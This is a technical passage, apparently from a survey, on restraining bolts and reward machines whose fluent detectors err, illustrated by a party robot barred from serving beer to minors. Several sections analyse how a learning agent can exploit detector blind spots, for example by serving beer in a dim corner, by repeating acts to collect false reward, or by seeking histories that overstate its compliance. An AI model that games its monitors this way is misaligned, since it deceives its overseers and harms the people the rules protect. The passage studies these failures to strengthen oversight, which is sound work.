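The act need not have anything to do with the task. For an act that the detector scores at p, k repetitions earn a total of

r · (1 − (1 − p)^k),

which approaches the full reward for any p above zero. Take the party robot's duty to return its tray to the kitchen at some point. If an image classifier scores "in the kitchen" at 0.05 whenever the robot stands in a certain corridor, the robot collects 90% of the reward by standing there for 45 steps. It cannot collect more than r in total, since the payments are changes in a probability. The result is a false record of a completed duty rather than an endless supply of reward.

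Under a prohibition, double counting works against the agent. Suppose the robot serves ten beers to one guest whom the detector never reports as a minor. The guest's age is a single fact, so the belief in KEPT should fall to 0.97 at the first beer and stay there. The independent update instead lowers the belief with every beer, and it reaches 0.77 after ten. This is unfair to an obedient robot, but it gains no extra reward from the repetition.

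An exact belief would remove the incentive to repeat. If b(MET) at the end of an episode equals P(MET | h), then for every policy π

E[r · b(MET)] = r · P(MET),

where both sides assume that the agent follows π. The expected payment is thus equal to the expected true reward, and no policy can gain from the detector's errors on average.

This would be hard to achieve with a bolt. In the setting of Li and colleagues, P(q | h) is the same for every policy, because h is the agent's own history and contains everything the policy acts on. The authority, however, has only its own detectors' readings, and the correct prior for those depends on how the robot chooses its guests, as in the previous section.

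A learned whole-history model needs training histories with known automaton states, which an authority could get from a simulator but not from its ordinary detectors. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from. If the bolt rewards the agent according to the model's output, the agent has a reason to seek out histories in which the model overestimates its compliance.

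### Agents paid according to a belief

Parac and Ardon point out that Li and colleagues do not specify how to reward an agent whose machine state is uncertain. In *RM-VLM*, the agent is rewarded according to the change in expected reward under its belief, so it loses some of that reward if later reports lower the belief. The experiments used real detectors instead of artificial noise. Gemma 4, an open-weight model that accepts images, detected which fluents held in pictures of a simulated robot arm handling a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube.

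These conditions make repeated errors more likely. The model looked at every tenth frame, and the researchers interpolated the labels in between, so one mistake could last for many frames. The model correctly judged whether the drawer was open in 75% of frames, but whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm actually completed the task.

| Task | Single state | Independent belief | Fuller belief | True labels |
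|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The independent belief was no better than a single state on any task. The fuller belief did as well as true labels on three of the four tasks. Its lead over the other two methods may be partly due to its machine, which had extra states for steps such as unlocking the drawer that the other two lacked. Switching to another learning algorithm with the same rewards raised success on the closing and locking task from 0.53 to 0.92 but worsened results on both cube tasks.

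Even so, these agents had little chance to discover that a useless act could be rewarded. They learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not try actions to see which were rewarded. The researchers also tested each agent at intervals during training and kept the version that performed best, which would tend to discard one that had learned only to satisfy the detector. In the same paper's grid world, agents could explore freely, but the detector was almost perfect.

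Prob-IRM's agents explored freely while earning rewards based on a belief. Parac and colleagues write that double counting had "minimal practical impact" in their experiments, but they report no run that isolates it. It also does no harm in their example of the agent at the wall, because the agent really is at the coffee machine and a belief of 0.96 is closer to the truth than 0.65. Double counting can do harm only where the detector keeps reporting something false.

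The test with trained classifiers by Parac and colleagues probably included cells where the classifier made the same mistake on every visit. In the office world, the agent observes only its position, and a linear classifier gives the same score whenever its input is the same, so it repeats its mistakes in the same cells. This may have contributed to the agents' poor results there, although the classifiers' general weakness alone could explain them. Parac and colleagues do not describe what the agents did instead of delivering coffee, so it is unclear whether any of them learned to stay in a cell that the classifier mistook for the office.

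## Detectors learned from data or from reward

The detectors in the earlier sections were ready-made, as they are in most papers on restraining bolts. In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi work out the clock that Favorito had proposed, but the program that extracts fluents from the world is still a finished module. *Reward Machines* (2020) listed learning a machine and its labelling function together as an open problem.

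An authority can get a detector in three ways, which differ in what ties a report of *minor* to actual minors.

| Source of the detector | What the authority supplies | What gives each fluent its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Images marked with the fluents that hold in them | The marks |
| Rewards and a known rule | The automaton and correct rewards | The fluent's role in the rule |
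| A vision-language model | A question in words about each fluent | The words |

### Labelled examples

In supervised training, a person or a simulator labels which fluents hold in each image, and a classifier learns to reproduce the labels. The linear classifiers in Parac and colleagues' office world learned this way, as do the detectors in Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a 2025 method that Parac and Ardon used for comparison.

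The main drawback is the labelling effort, especially for rare fluents. In a simulated 3D room that Parac and Ardon used, a fluent such as "the agent picks up a red object" held in about 1% of frames, so a person would have to look through about 100 frames to find one example.

People also make mistakes, particularly about fluents with a threshold, such as "near". In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations such as "closer to", but only 71.3% of questions about whether objects were near. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, an authority that writes a rule about standing "near" the medicine cabinet should define the distance before anyone starts labelling.

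### Neural reward machines

Suppose that nobody labels the images, but the authority knows after each episode whether the robot kept the rule. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, train a detector from this kind of information. Their method needs the automaton, the images from each episode and the true rewards. It works as follows:

1. A neural network takes the current image and gives a probability for each symbol. The probabilities add up to 1, because the method assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each step.
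2. The program stores the automaton as one matrix per symbol. The matrix M_i gives the next state for every current state when symbol i holds. If p_t(i) is the network's probability for symbol i, and q_t is the list of state probabilities, then

   q_t = Σ p_t(i) · q_{t−1} M_i,

   where the sum runs over the symbols.
3. Another matrix, R, turns the state probabilities into a probability for each possible reward: r_t = q_t R.
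4. The program compares this prediction with the reward that actually came. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the true reward.
5. All these steps are differentiable, so the program can calculate how each weight in the network affects the loss, and adjust it. The automaton does not change.

Step 2 is the independent belief update from the earlier sections, restricted to one symbol per step. Unlike in those sections, the program works backwards from the reward to correct the detector.

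Suppose the rule is that the robot must visit the kitchen at some point, with a single reward at the end. In a three-image episode, the untrained network gives *kitchen* probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The predicted probability of MET is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.71. If the robot earned the reward, the loss is 0.34. Raising any of the three outputs would reduce the loss, but raising the third has at least twice the effect of raising either of the others, so the network mostly learns that the third image shows the kitchen. If the robot did not earn the reward, the loss is 1.24 and training lowers all three outputs.

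This training also counteracts the double counting described in the previous section. If the robot waits in the corridor until the belief in MET reaches 0.90 and the true reward is zero, the loss is 2.3, and the network learns to lower its *kitchen* score for the corridor.

All this requires rewards that don't come from the detector. An authority could get them from a simulator during training, or from a person who reviews each evening and decides whether the robot kept the rule.

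The assumption of one symbol per step also suits a bolt poorly, because *alcohol* and *minor* can both be true at the same step. The authority would have to define a separate symbol for each combination.

#### The Minecraft-like experiments

Umili and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The five symbols were these four items and "empty cell". The agent saw its coordinates in one version and a 64-by-64-pixel image of the grid in the other. The eight rules included visiting two items in any order, visiting them in a fixed order, and doing either while avoiding a third. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the network trained on the recorded episodes every 120 episodes.

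Over five runs per task, these agents earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network and no automaton, and nearly as much as agents with a standard reward machine and correct labels. They came closest to the reward-machine agents when they saw coordinates. The agents with recurrent networks did worst under rules with prohibitions. The paper reports the agents' rewards but not how often the detector named the symbols correctly.

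The agents received a reward for each step of progress through the automaton, because a single reward at the end gave too little information to train the detector. When the task is to visit three items in any order, a final reward shows only that the last image contains one of the three. To reward each step correctly, an authority must already be able to detect the fluents, so it has little reason to learn a detector. A simulator can give these rewards, but a person who gives one verdict per evening can't.

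### Fluents that rewards cannot tell apart

The bolt's rule about alcohol, "always not (*alcohol* and *minor*)", treats its two fluents symmetrically. It would therefore forbid the same situations even if a detector learned the fluents the wrong way round, reporting *minor* when the glass contains beer and *alcohol* when the guest is a child.

| Serving | Correct reports | Swapped reports | Verdict in both cases |
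|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade to an adult | None | None | Kept |
| Beer to an adult | *Alcohol* | *Minor* | Kept |
| Lemonade to a child | *Minor* | *Alcohol* | Kept |
| Beer to a child | Both | Both | Broken |

The verdicts agree for every possible serving, so the rewards do too, and no amount of training on rewards from this rule can correct the swap.

Umili and colleagues call such an error an unremovable reasoning shortcut. Formally, it is a renaming α that replaces each symbol with a symbol (not necessarily a different one for each) and leaves the automaton's output unchanged on every possible sequence. They wrote a program to find all such renamings for a given rule. It takes under a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for checking every renaming in turn. With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings, and these are the numbers that leave all rewards unchanged, including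 the correct one:

| Rule | Renamings that fit |
|---|---|
| Eventually a; eventually b | 54 |
| Eventually a, then b | 27 |
| Eventually a; eventually b; never c | 8 |
| Eventually a; eventually b; never c; never d | 8 |
| Eventually a, then b; never c | 4 |

The 54 are the two ways to assign a and b times the 27 ways to confuse the three symbols the rule doesn't mention. Fixing the order of a and b removes the swap. With two prohibitions, the detector can swap c and d or report both as c, since either c or d breaks the rule.

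These counts assume that training covers every possible sequence. Real training covers far fewer, so a detector can learn further shortcuts. If all the minors at the training parties sit at the children's table, a detector that has learned to recognise the table predicts every reward correctly. A classifier trained on labelled images can make the same mistake, but in that case the authority can add a picture of a child sitting somewhere else.

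#### Why the authority needs the right names

A swap does no harm to an agent that only has to earn the reward under the rule "eventually a; eventually b". After visiting a, the agent sees the automaton state for "b done". This label is wrong in the same way every time, so the agent still learns to go to b next and collects the full reward.

The authority also uses the fluents for other purposes. It may add a rule that no one may serve minors after ten o'clock. With the swapped detector, the bolt would penalize the robot for serving beer to adults late and ignore it serving lemonade to children late. If the authority reads the log to see how many minors came to the party, it will get the number of beers instead. And if it raises the drinking age and replaces only the part of the detector called *minor*, it will replace the part that actually recognizes beer.

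Merging two events is just as bad for record-keeping. Suppose one rule forbids the robot from entering either the medicine store or the nursery. A detector that reports entry to either room as "nursery" gives correct rewards, but an authority investigating missing medicine would search the wrong room's records.

#### When the automaton is also unknown

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, drop the assumption that the rule is known. Their program starts with a random detector and random matrices for the automaton, and trains both on the same loss. Lowering a setting called the temperature pushes the automaton's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so it behaves more like an ordinary automaton with definite transitions.

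Dewidar and Umili repeated the earlier experiments with the correct number of symbols, five, and with either 5 or 30 automaton states. These agents generally received more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially under rules with prohibitions. The number of states made little difference. They attribute the advantage under prohibitions to the immediate negative reward for a violation, which shows the program exactly which image mattered.

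For an authority, however, the symbols of such a machine have no meaning until someone inspects them. Five symbols can be numbered in 120 ways, and if the program renumbers the matrices to match, all 120 predict the rewards equally well. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead approaches the same joint problem by representing the unknown transitions and labels as yes-or-no variables and searching for values that fit recorded trajectories. The user can add constraints from prior knowledge of the machine, which can restore the meaning of some symbols. A bolt's authority already has this knowledge because it writes the rule, and it has no reason not to use it.

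### One detector for many rules

Adding a second rule can eliminate a shortcut that the first allows. A detector that swaps a and b can still predict rewards under "eventually a; eventually b" but not under "eventually a, then b", so it must name both symbols correctly to predict rewards under both rules. A single rule requiring four of the five symbols in a fixed order would allow only the correct naming.

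Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, apply this on a large scale. They train one detector and one policy on 10,000 rules, each with its own automaton, then test the agent on rules it has not seen. The agent receives a reward only at the end of an episode, which is 1 if it has satisfied the rule, −1 if it can no longer satisfy it, and 0 otherwise. This avoids the step-by-step rewards of the 2024 method, but the authority still needs a correct verdict on every episode.

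The agent here receives each new rule as a formula, so its detector must use the right names. If the detector swapped *egg* and *door*, the agent would carry out "egg, then door" backwards. Success on unseen rules is therefore indirect evidence that the names are correct, whereas high reward under a single rule is not.

The experiments used two simulated worlds. The first is a 7-by-7 grid with two cells each for a pickaxe, lava, a door, an apple and an egg. The program moves the items at the start of each episode because, with a fixed layout, the detector could memorise one image per symbol. The second, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones. "Ordered visits" are one or more sequences of places to visit, and "visits with a prohibition" add a symbol to avoid until the task is done. The table gives average returns with the learned detector before the slash and with correct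 labels after it.

| World and type of rule | Rules like those in training | Longer sequences | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered visits | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Grid, visits with a prohibition | 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.767 / 0.745 | 0.962 / 0.964 |
| FlatWorld, ordered visits | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.930 / 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, visits with a prohibition | **−0.008 / 0.002** | **−0.207 / −0.175** | **−0.185 / −0.152** |

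In the grid, using the learned detector barely reduced the agents' performance. The detector became accurate within a million frames, about 5% of a training run, and faster when the rules included prohibitions. An earlier method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu, which also works without known labels, scored nearly as well on the simpler ordered visits but about zero on prohibitions.

In FlatWorld, the detector's accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100%, because it is hard to see whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone, which is the threshold problem again. All the agents failed on prohibitions, including those with correct labels, so the detector was not the main cause. An authority should still be careful about judging a detector by the agent's success, or an agent by its detector's accuracy. Here an agent with a fairly accurate detector learned a policy that broke the rules about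 as often as it satisfied them, or more often.

Pannacci and colleagues' symbols all depend on the agent's location. They leave symbols that depend on other things, and noisy images, to future work, but the party rule requires a detector that can handle both.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so an authority can show it a frame and ask, "Is the drawer open?" This method needs no labelled training set, and the wording of the question defines the fluent. Li and colleagues' test with GPT-4o was an early example.

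In Parac and Ardon's experiments, Gemma 4 received a description of the scene and answered one question per fluent. In the grid world, it also received two reference images, one in which the fluent held and one in which it didn't. Precision in the table is the share of positive reports that were correct.

| Fluent | Share of frames where it holds | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
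| Grid: agent on a given colour or shape (average) | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| 3D room: agent picks up an object of a given colour or shape (average) | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Robot arm: cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Robot arm: drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Robot arm: drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Robot arm: window fully open | 36.1% | **59.0%** | 42.8% | 40.3% |

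The window detector was less accurate than a program that always answered "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time because the window was fully open in only 36.1% of frames. Gemma reported an open window in 40% of the frames where it was fully open and in 30% of those where it wasn't, so its reports carried very little information. The question specified that a partly open window did not count and explained where the handle should be. Clear wording gives the fluent the right meaning but doesn't guarantee that the model can detect it.

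Asking Gemma at every step was too slow for agents that learn by acting, so Parac and Ardon trained a small network to reproduce its answers. In the grid, this network was more accurate than Gemma, with a precision that rounds to 100%. This is probably because the nearly 47,000 frames contain only about 640 different pictures (ten layouts times 64 cells), and the network learns Gemma's most common answer for each, which removes occasional mistakes but keeps consistent ones. For the window, the network was slightly worse than Gemma, at 58.3%.

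#### Visual reliability in late 2026

The strongest models interpret images better than Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models from leading providers answer easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants.

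The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text.

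A bolt's detector has to check for the same thing at every step of an episode, as the light and viewing angle change, so the consistency score is the more relevant of the two. But the questions are harder for models than a random sample would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't give an error rate for ordinary scenes. They may be closer to how a detector would perform if the bolt's agent learned to seek out the scenes the detector gets wrong.

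Two other tests suggest that an authority would catch only some of a model's mistakes by asking several models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models, which did not yet include GPT-6 Astra, all failed on 461 of 2,876 visual questions (16%) in each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers about pictures and traced 53% to perception. On tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so a majority vote among them would confirm the mistake.

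Models' strengths also vary by fluent. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. An authority should therefore test a model on its own fluents and its own camera's images, so it still needs some labelled examples. Parac and Ardon also needed labelled examples to estimate the error rates for their belief update.

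### When the agent's behaviour changes

Whichever way the authority gets its detector, it measures the accuracy on recordings, and some policy produced those recordings. Let e(x) be the probability that the detector errs in situation x, and d_π(x) the share of time that policy π spends there. The error rate under that policy is

error(π) = Σ d_π(x) · e(x).

Training the agent changes d_π even if the detector, and therefore e, stays the same. Suppose the age detector always misses minors who stand in front of a bright window and makes no other errors. In the recordings, 1% of servings to minors took place there, so the measured miss rate is 1%. If the trained robot makes half of its servings to minors at the window, the miss rate rises to 50%. The window is a blind spot, a situation in which the detector misses a fluent much more often than usual, and it is hard to see in the average over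 the recordings.

The formula also limits the error rate's growth to C-fold if no situation is more than C times as common under the new policy as in the recordings. In the example, C is 50. If the new policy reaches situations that never occur in the recordings, there is no such limit, because the authority has not measured e there.

The usual accuracy figures can change even without a blind spot. From Gemma's results for the drawer, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.67. Suppose both stay fixed while the agent changes how often the drawer is open:

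| Share of frames with the drawer open | Accuracy | Reports of "open" that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 13% |
| 32% (as recorded) | 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% |

Once an agent learns to keep the drawer shut, the detector's reports of an open drawer become much less reliable. The same thing happened with the age detector when the robot learned to refuse minors.

Evidence from trained agents is limited. One example is the mining robot that kept digging in the same place. Most of the detector's inputs therefore came from one square, which would be only one of many in a random recording. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an early version of Li and colleagues' work, describes the robot's behavior as exploiting the detector's errors.

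Parac and Ardon's grid world showed no sign of this problem. Agents that explored freely did equally well whether their detector had learned from Gemma's labels or from true ones. However, both detectors were trained on the same recordings, so a change in behaviour would have affected both groups. The grid world also has only 640 possible pictures, far fewer than a hospital or a party, so the recordings leave few situations uncovered.

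Neural reward machines reduce the mismatch because the detector keeps learning from the agent's latest episodes. Pannacci and colleagues also save every episode in which the detector's reports show the rule as satisfied or broken but the true reward is zero. In these episodes, the agent has run into a detection error that changes the verdict on the rule. An authority with an independent verdict on each episode could retrain its detector on such cases, as a later section discusses.

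## When an undetected violation pays more than obedience

A blind spot does the most damage when the agent can gain from a violation there. Whether the agent can gain depends on how much the violation earns, how much reward is at stake, and how much more often the detectors report a violation than wrongly report obedience.

### The condition for obedience

Suppose a minor asks the party robot for a beer, and the robot can bring either the beer or a lemonade. Four numbers describe the choice:

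- g is the extra ordinary reward for bringing the beer.
- r is the stake, which the bolt pays at the end unless it has reported a violation.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that the bolt reports a violation if the robot brings the beer.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports one if the robot brings the lemonade.

Leaving out the reward that both drinks have in common, obeying is worth r(1 − f) on average and violating is worth g + r(1 − d). Obeying therefore pays only if

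r(d − f) > g.

The stake deters violations only in proportion to d − f, the amount by which a violation raises the chance of a report, so a high detection rate is not enough. A detector that reports a violation 90% of the time regardless of what the robot brings has no deterrent effect, because d and f are both 0.9.

Let g = 2, r = 10 and f = 0.05, and suppose the bolt's camera works well in a bright hall but badly in a dim corner.

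| Place | d | Value of obeying | Value of violating | r(d − f) | The robot brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright hall | 0.9 | 9.5 | 3 | 8.5 | Lemonade |
| Dim corner | 0.2 | 9.5 | 10 | 1.5 | **Beer** |

By the authority's own standard, obeying in the corner is much better than violating. With perfect detection, obeying would be worth 10 and violating 2. With the weak camera, violating is worth 0.5 more than obeying.

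### Raising the stake

A larger stake r can make obedience the better choice. In the corner, this happens once r exceeds 2/0.15, or about 13.3. But the robot also loses the stake when there is a false alarm, so raising r increases an obedient robot's losses. The table gives the smallest stake that works at each detection rate, and the average amount an obedient robot then loses to false alarms at each opportunity.

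| d | Smallest stake | Average loss when obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 13.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.05 | None | |

Losses from false alarms can discourage legal behaviour. At a stake of 13.3, a robot that earns less than 0.67 for delivering a lemonade to a minor does better to deliver nothing, if a robot carrying no drink cannot set off a false alarm.

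When d equals f, as in the last row, violating is better than obeying by g, whatever the stake r. A larger stake increases the advantage of violating if d is below f. This could happen if the detector recognises beer by the pint glass and the bar starts serving lemonade in pint glasses and beer in paper cups.

### Several opportunities, one stake

The condition above covers a single opportunity. Over a whole evening, the robot has less to lose than r, because BROKEN is absorbing and a robot in that state can bring beer to every remaining minor at no further cost. What it really stands to lose is the difference between the value of continuing from KEPT and the value of continuing from BROKEN. Call this difference S_k when k more opportunities will follow the present one. As long as the robot obeys,

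S_0 = r and S_k = (1 − f) S_{k−1} − g.

With the numbers above, the values of S_k are 10, 7.5, 5.1, 2.9 and 0.7. In the bright hall, the robot obeys only while S_k is above 2/0.85, or about 2.4. If it expects up to four minors, it therefore refuses beer to all of them. If it expects five, it serves the first one, even though the camera detects nine in ten violations. For the robot to refuse all of ten minors, r would have to exceed 27.

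An authority that checks the condition for only one serving can thus set a stake that fails to deter violations over a whole evening. It could avoid this by penalizing the robot for each reported violation instead of giving one reward at the end. Then r(d − f) > g is the right test at every serving.

### Errors that vary by place

Unlike in the dim corner, a robot whose camera has an intermittent fault cannot tell when detection is poor. The detection rate is 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so the robot has to make one choice based on the average, 0.55. Since 10 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 5 is greater than 2, it always obeys, even when the detection rate is 0.2.

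Tie the same two rates to the hall and the corner, and the robot can obey in one and violate in the other, because its position is among its own features. It may also go looking for the corner. Suppose guests collect drinks wherever the robot stops, and going to the corner costs the robot 0.3. Handing over beer in the corner is then worth 9.7, against 9.5 for lemonade in the hall, so the robot takes the minors' beers to the corner. To prevent this, the condition has to hold for every place x that the robot can reach, at a cost of c(x):

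r(d(x) − f) > g − c(x).

This condition must hold even in the place where it is hardest to satisfy, and an average detection rate can hide a failure there. If 90% of the servings in the authority's recordings took place in the hall, the measured detection rate is 0.83 and r = 10 looks more than sufficient.

Here, "place" means anything the robot can observe that correlates with the detection rate, such as the time of day, the type of glass or the number of people in front of the camera.

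### How a learner finds the corner

The robot can find this policy without a model of the camera. Q-learning estimates the total reward that follows each action in each situation, and adjusts the estimate after every try. Early in training the robot tries actions at random, so it sometimes brings beer to a minor in the hall and sometimes in the corner. Afterwards it usually loses the stake if it was in the hall and usually keeps it if it was in the corner. The estimates for serving the minor move towards 3 in the hall and 10 in the corner, and the robot ends up choosing the action with the highest estimate in each place.

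The bolt helps with this by passing q to the robot. After each serving, q shows whether the detectors reported a violation, so the robot doesn't have to wait until the end of the evening to learn which servings lost it the stake.

The smaller the gain from violating, the longer the robot takes to learn this. In the corner, the two actions are worth 10 and 9.5, which is a small difference compared with the spread of individual outcomes, so the robot would need several hundred tries of each to tell them apart reliably. If the corner were completely dark, violating there would be worth 12, and about a dozen tries would be enough. A short training run may therefore end before the robot has found a small blind spot, so its obedience during that run is weak evidence of what it would do after more training.

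*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 surprising results from machine learning, makes the same point about agents in the video game NetHack. Many agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal. According to the paper, the agents had no information that this was undesirable and "were simply maximizing the feedback provided to them".

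An agent with a restraining bolt has even less reason to obey than the car that reversed through red lights. The car lost true reward for every violation, while the party robot in the corner loses reward only for violations that the detectors register.

### The corrupted-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this problem into a general form. Their model is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a corruption function C. In each state s, C takes the true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

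observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in most states C returns the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment, including the true rewards.

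Random noise is a milder problem because it averages out, and most learning methods allow for it. A corrupted reward is wrong on average, so more data only reinforces the error. The reward in the dim corner is corrupted in this sense, because the expected reward is wrong even though each report is random.

#### The impossibility result

If nothing limits the true rewards or the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a second one, in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so it can't do well in both.

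An authority faces a similar ambiguity when it reads its own log. If the log shows no violations in the corner for an evening, the robot may have served only lemonade there, or the camera may be unable to detect beer.

#### Assumptions that are not enough

Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common (for example, at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2).

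Even so, there are sets of worlds that meet all of these conditions in which two natural agents do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, each agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. One maximises the observed reward, as the party robot does, and goes wherever corruption makes that reward highest. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, but it cannot find out which states are corrupt. After exploring, it still settles on the state whose observed reward looks best to it, which may be corrupt.

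#### Two ways out

The first remedy lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a supervisor in the kitchen about the shower. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is there, so it gets no evidence that contradicts an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that with this remedy the agent can learn the true rewards, provided it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer, and three observations are enough when one state is corrupt.

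The proof assumes that an error depends on where the observer is and not on what it observes. A dirty lens fits this assumption because a second camera can record the same serving clearly, but darkness violates it because it affects every camera pointed at the corner. Someone who watches the dark recording in a bright office still can't identify the glass. Counting the bottles behind the bar would be a better check because the count doesn't depend on the light in the corner. Audits, covered in the next section, need the same kind of independence.

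The other remedy, quantilisation, needs no additional information. The agent finds the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. This works if good states far outnumber corrupt ones. Under the assumptions above, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, an agent using the best threshold loses at most about 0.06 per step.

Everitt and colleagues compared this with Q-learning on a small grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles that gave 0.1. The table gives rewards after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

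| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilising, true (threshold 0.2) | Quantilising, true (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | **0.01** | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | **0.03** | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | **0.01** | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Adding goal tiles made no real difference, because the observed reward was still slightly higher on the corrupt tile than on any of them.

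The quantilising agent's results varied widely between runs. With four goal tiles, it should settle on the corrupt tile about one time in five. The results for a single goal tile don't match the published definition, under which both thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from and the average should be about 0.45 in either case. The program probably selected tiles in some other way, so these figures are little help in choosing a threshold.

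For a restraining bolt, quantilisation has a practical drawback. The authority did not build the agent and cannot decide how it chooses its actions.

In the model, the agent always knows its true state. An agent with a restraining bolt may not, because part of its state, q, comes from the same detectors as the reward. Everitt and colleagues list the case where the state signal is corrupt as an open question.

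### Normative restraining bolts

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) of TU Wien present the version of the restraining bolt that comes closest to solving for r. They wanted agents to follow social and legal norms, many of which apply only in certain conditions. They found that agents under the original bolt can stall, like a party robot that stands in a corner and collects r at every step.

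In one example, a merchant collects resources and sells them at a market, but the rule forbids cutting wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant avoids cutting wood only if r is above 103, and goes to market instead of lingering on the way only if r is below 60, so no value of r achieves both. Giving r once at the end would stop the lingering, but the merchant would again have only a single reward at stake for the whole episode.

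A normative restraining bolt punishes violations instead. Each formula describes a violation, such as "at some point, the merchant is at a tree and cuts wood". When the automaton reports the violation, the agent loses r, and the automaton returns to an earlier state so that it can report the next one.

Neufeld and colleagues introduced this reset so that agents would still have a reason to obey after an unavoidable violation. It also helps with faulty detectors. A false alarm leads to one punishment, but the next reported violation will bring another, so the agent always has a further punishment to avoid. And because each reported violation is punished separately, the punishment at stake doesn't shrink as the number of opportunities to violate grows.

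#### Calculating the punishment

The 2024 bolts used punishments chosen by hand, from 5 to 120. A year later Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, showed how to calculate them. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each goal has its own value function.) The authority ranks its norms. A program computes every policy that is optimal for some set of punishments, and selects the one that has the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then of the next, and so on. It then solves a linear program for the smallest punishments that make this policy the most rewarding:

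minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V(chosen policy) ≥ w · V(other policy) + ε for every other policy.

Here V lists a policy's values, with violations counted negatively, w lists the punishments followed by a 1 for the ordinary reward, and ε is a small positive number. For a ban on cutting wood, the calculated punishment was 88.1. For a merchant who had to reach the market by sunset and, if possible, avoid dangerous areas, the punishments were 15.5 and 57.5, and calculating them took about two and a half hours.

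An optimal policy under these punishments is guaranteed to minimise violations in the ranked order, provided the labelling function returns the facts without error.

#### Does the calculation survive imperfect detection?

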